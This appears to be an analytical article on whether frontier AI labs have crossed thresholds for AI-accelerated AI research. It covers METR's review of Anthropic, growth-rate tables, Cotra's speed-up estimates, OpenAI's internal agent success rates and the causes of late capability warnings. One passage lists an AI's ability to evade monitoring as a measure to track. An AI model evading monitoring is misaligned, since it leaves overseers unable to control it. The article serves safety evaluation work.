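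On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic said the same week, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

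If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, nearly four months passed before the public heard about it. The outside assessment took 11 weeks of that time.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's main assessment, also published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

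The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the slope of AECI scores before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

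The interval in the second row covers only uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa notes, the wider range in the third row comes from changing assumptions such as how difficulty varies among tasks, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure across all developers is lower. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors.

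Anthropic redacted evidence that included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers can therefore examine the index, which leaves the answer uncertain, but they cannot see the evidence that gave METR more confidence.

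A threshold for the rate of progress also has a built-in delay, because an analyst needs several releases to tell a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump. One of dprkay's graphs of the METR data has a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. After three months at the new rate, a model would be only 3.4 points above the old trend, and a single unusually good model could produce a gap that large. When dprkay fitted both a jump at the larger Mythos models and a change of slope, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one.

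### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Anthropic's threshold also requires a judgement about what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's did much the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because they were not yet good enough. The second could simply be the same improvement in training, arriving later at a different company.

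Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Those three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers for use in training. But even if a change in training explains the 2024 acceleration, AI could still have helped speed up progress in 2026. METR had also seen evidence about Anthropic that nostalgebraist had not.

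If AI really did double Anthropic's rate of progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms contribute a share s of the original growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

1 + 1/s

This gives 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Research output depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output varies with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 for labour. Since each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, Cotra raises the current figure to about 10.

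Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement may be a coincidence. People can misjudge their own speed, and the calculation depends on an assumed balance between labour and compute.

The speed-up so far also doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reports becoming much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that this would set off an accelerating feedback loop. Extra labour appears to have helped a great deal without more compute, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit progress later.

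### Kaplan's case for several measures

Pachocki had proposed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In a December 2026 response, Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but argues that a limit based on it would have three drawbacks. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them: loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or evaluate a model, and a limit could push development towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

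The summary's figures illustrate the first drawback. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and a score of 137, while o3 had a worse loss of about 0.902 but a higher score of 149. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two on this index.

Kaplan proposes tracking several things together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out related measures for publication: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The last can be hard to check from outside. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic planned to have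 METR check how it split computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, it published a report on how unevenly its agents performed in real research.

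EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates from that report. Success means an agent completed the task without human intervention, and task length is the estimated time a person would take. The last two rows below are a rough reconstruction, made by placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's usual curve through the two points.

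| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to the pace on METR's benchmark, but the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which makes the fitted curve flatter. The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups.

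Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An average success rate can therefore hide both work agents already do well and work that still needs people.

### Naam's critique of benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch index into METR-style horizons and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

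Naam blames the benchmarks' reliance on clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's recent pace of 110 days per doubling, a developer who relied on the benchmark would expect a given level of real research ability about 18 months too early, and even earlier if the gap keeps growing.

One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the Epoch index may not be the best starting point. This is a serious problem because the conversion from index scores to horizons has been tested least on the most capable models. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could help explain why Naam's estimate for the best model anywhere, 26.7 hours, is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, but it can't explain the 33-fold gap, which compares estimates for the same models.

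The third objection is that some real tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete 20% of the tasks that researchers give to agents, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length, so the 80% horizon would not exist. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, removing them from the October figures would raise the reconstructed 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 34. If 30% were impossible, the horizon would be about an hour and 20 minutes, which is a large correction but accounts for only a fivefold difference.

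The strict definition of success could account for more of the gap, since an agent may still save a researcher hours even if the researcher has to correct it once. This matters a lot for Anthropic's threshold because agents can speed up research without finishing long tasks alone, and METR described most of the current help as assistance to human researchers.

By another standard, time horizons gave warning too late. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* reviews Cotra's January 2026 forecast that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The long-run trend alone implied less than 20. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by November models were reportedly finishing tasks about a working week long, near the top of Cotra's range.

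Both findings can be true. Progress on checkable software tasks was faster than the trend suggested, and those tasks were a poor guide to independent work inside a research company. The benchmark may be a better guide to hacking, because attackers can choose targets that suit their tools and can usually tell when they have succeeded.

### Five causes of delay

Late detection can have several causes, and a better scale addresses only some of them. The sizes below are rough and come from different situations, so they can't be added up.

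| Cause | Example | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Limited range of the test | Saturated cyber tests hid the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | About two months until Epoch AI's index showed it |
| Weak elicitation | AISI's best cyber horizon rose from 2 to 14 hours with a larger token budget | 13 months of progress at the earlier trend |
| Infrequent testing | A suite that evaluators run every six months | Three months on average |
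| Wrong tasks | A general index with almost no hacking tests, or knowledge tests for laboratory skill | Unknown, and can make warnings early or late |
| Slow assessment and decisions | Anthropic's July models, if they had crossed the early warning threshold | Nearly four months |

Weak elicitation has the largest figure in the table, though the 14-hour estimate is uncertain. It is also the easiest cause to isolate, because a tester can run the same model on the same tasks with a larger budget. But stronger elicitation can make the range problem worse, as AISI found with its cyber horizons.

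Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a test run every six months could miss a whole generation. Testing more often helps only if evaluators can get access to the models. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. At Anthropic, METR could date each model from the day most employees could use it, which outsiders who see only public launches can't do.

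A poor choice of tasks is harder to detect because the scores can look reasonable. The usual remedy is to compare those scores with results closer to the danger, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory and Naam did with OpenAI's research. These comparisons also come late, and each covers only a few models.

Slow decisions can waste any lead time the tests provide. Bova and colleagues say competition and motivated reasoning might keep developers from acting even on accurate results. There is no public evidence that either caused the delay at Anthropic. But more precise tests would probably have shortened that delay very little, since the company's private estimate in August was already just below two.
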